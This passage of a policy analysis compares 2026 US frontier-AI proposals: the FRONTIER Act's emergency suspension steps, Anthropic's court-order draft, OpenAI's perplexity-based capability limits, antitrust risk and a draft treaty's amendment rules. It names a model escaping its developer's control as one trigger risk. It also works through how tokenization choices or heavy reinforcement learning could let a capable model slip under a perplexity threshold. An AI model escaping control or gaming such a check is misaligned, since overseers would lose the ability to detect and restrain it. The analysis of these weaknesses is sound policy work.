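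Many safety groups oppose such an override. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked Congress to set a federal minimum and let states add to it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state laws, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed.

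A federal minimum would let states continue to update their rules when Congress did not. But someone would have to decide which law was stricter, which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require an annual audit by an auditor the state chooses, while federal law requires one every six months by an auditor the developer chooses.

### Who must act first to stop a dangerous model

The bills also differ on emergencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The procedure has several steps:

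1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to prove that the evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
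4. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

This solves part of the problem with emergency powers, because a restriction cannot continue by default. But the official who imposes the order also decides the hearing and the renewal. Apart from constitutional claims, courts could review the order only once it was final, and they could overturn it only if it was unlawful or clearly unreasonable.

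Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The model would stay available until the court ruled, even if officials were already convinced of the danger.

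Anthropic had reason to prefer that a judge rule first, since in June the Commerce Department had given it ninety minutes to comply with an export order. A judge would also provide the independent check that the FRONTIER Act lacks at the start. But a ruling takes time, and the case for acting before one depends on how large a disaster might be.

Suppose a suspension costs a developer $20 million a day and a court takes 30 days to rule. Suspending before the ruling would cost the developer $600 million. For a disaster that would cause $1 billion of damage, this is worthwhile only if the chance of it happening in those 30 days is above 60 per cent. For a $100 billion disaster, a chance above 0.6 per cent is enough. Immediate orders therefore make most sense for disasters far above the minimum in either bill. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary act at once but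 requiring a judge to confirm the order within, say, 10 days.

The draft would also have evaluators register with the Commerce Department without meeting any federal standard. They could change their tests freely, and nobody would have to check that the new tests were better. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. He still called the overall plan "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

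Both bills would stop other federal agencies from blocking a model in this way. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only one that federal officials, including the president, could use against an imminent catastrophic risk. Another order like the one in June would be unenforceable if it were based substantially on such a risk, although officials could give a different reason, such as espionage. The clause would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill that gives emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, as *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, explains. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have to settle which department was in charge.

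### The Senate and the next Congress

Senators have discussed a more flexible approach. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September on a possible duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let Washington block unsafe models and override state laws, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Its drafters are the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

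A duty of care hardly needs amending, because what counts as "reasonable" steps changes with technology and practice, much as "state of the art" does in the EU Code. But a developer may learn what was reasonable only after a dispute. A duty could work well with published guidance, particularly if developers that followed the guidance had some protection until officials changed it.

In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards and update them as risks evolve, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* adds that independent auditors would check compliance before a model's release. The framework has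 no legislative text, so it doesn't specify how often the institute would update the standards or who could object.

Cantwell's plan matters more since Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. She could chair the committee again from January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses with the old Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan will depend less on Republican votes in the House, though President Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes.

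### Limits that move with capability

All these bills leave someone to decide when a rule should become stricter. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a more automatic approach. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

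The plan needs a measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose the model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next, over a text of N tokens. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

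A rule could bar anyone from using a model with a perplexity below 5 on an agreed set of texts until its developer has shown adequate safeguards. Nobody would have to decide when the rule applies, so a developer in a race could not postpone it and an official under political pressure could not bring it forward. Because everyone could foresee the trigger, this is the kind of rule that Kydland and Prescott thought governments could keep.

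Developers have reason to argue about the perplexity measure because the outcome now depends entirely on it. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with the values of −ln p adding up to 2,600 for each. One model splits the text into 1,300 tokens, which gives a perplexity of e^2, or 7.4. The other splits it into 2,000 shorter tokens, which gives e^1.3, or 3.7. Only the second model crosses the limit, though it predicts the text no better than the first.

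The drafters could fix this by measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token. Other problems are harder to fix. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan gave the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

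The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 4.9 and completes 30 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. Model B, which has had much more reinforcement learning, has a perplexity of 5.1 and completes 70 per cent. The rule would stop A but allow B, which would give developers a reason to build more models like B.

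A better rule might use several measures and apply when a model crosses the threshold on any of them. This would be harder to game but would produce more false alarms. The measures would still go out of date, so the agreement would need an amendment rule for replacing them. An automatic trigger would remove discretion over timing, but people would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

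In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

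A waiting period is easier to check than a limit on ability, but someone must still decide which models count as "much stronger". The rule would also become more restrictive as progress accelerated, which may suit its purpose. A 90-day wait takes up about half of the interval between such models if a developer produces one every six months, and nearly all of it if the developer produces one every three months. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

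### Why it matters who convenes the talks

Competitors that agree to limit their products may break antitrust law, even if their aim is safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will have to show more than similar public statements, because companies can share a view without agreeing to act on it.

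OpenAI's November proposal would carry more legal risk than such statements because it calls for an actual agreement among developers. The risk would return whenever the developers replaced a measure or changed a limit, since each revision would be a new agreement among competitors, and a company that disliked the change might sue.

In the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a private safety code that many governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against allowing plastic pipes at its annual meeting, where the proposal lost 394 to 390. The Court held that the usual antitrust protection for lobbying governments did not cover this campaign. Private bodies can still write safety standards, but they face less risk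 of lawsuits if their procedures keep companies with a financial interest from controlling the outcome.

If a government agency sets the limits after hearing from developers, each company is following the law rather than a private agreement. An industry body could also draft the limits for a regulator to approve, as power companies do under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. Either arrangement would reduce the legal risk and let people outside the industry take part. Companies would have much less protection if an official convened a meeting but left the decision to them.

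Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker to obtain, but officials could withdraw it, and it would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers. A statute would therefore better protect developers that want to agree on limits for years ahead.

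### Two levels of revision in a draft treaty

A limit that applied only in the United States could leave foreign developers free to continue. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, includes a draft treaty to restrict AI development worldwide. Article XIV of the treaty provides two ways to change the rules.

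The treaty's technical staff can change definitions and methods of implementation if a majority of the Executive Council agrees. Changes to the purpose of an article, or to the voting rules, need a formal amendment. Any country can propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and it fails if any party votes against it. An amendment that the Council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The parties also meet every three years to review the treaty.

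This resembles the Montreal Protocol's division between quick adjustments and slow amendments. Because the voting rules are in the category that is harder to change, a majority of the Council can't give itself more power. But a single objection blocks an amendment, whereas under the shipping convention more than a third of the governments must object. If 100 countries joined and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting, an amendment would pass 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100).

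Most updates would therefore have to go through the Council, so the boundary between the two categories matters. Suppose the Council redefined "training" to include small experiments that the treaty had always allowed. Supporters could call this a new definition, while opponents could say it changed the purpose of the article. Article XIV does not name anyone to settle the question. A short list of the numbers and terms the Council may change, with upper and lower bounds, would prevent some of these disputes.

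### The four questions for the 2026 proposals

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's capability limits | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change? | The Under Secretary, for minimum requirements and thresholds; verifiers, for their tests | Members of Congress, for the law; evaluators, for their tests | The developers that take part | Any member country; the technical staff, for definitions |
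| Who can block it? | A court, if a rule is unlawful; the Under Secretary can revoke a verifier's licence | Either chamber or, usually, the president | Each developer can refuse to agree | Any one country, for amendments; a Council majority, for definitions |
| How long does it take? | Reviews every one or two years; a higher threshold needs at least 180 days more | No fixed period | The next limit applies once a model reaches it; no schedule for changing the measure | 90 days for an amendment the Council recommends |
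| What applies if there is no agreement? | The old rules; emergency orders lapse | The old law; a model stays available until a judge blocks it | The current limit, for developers that still respect it | The old text |
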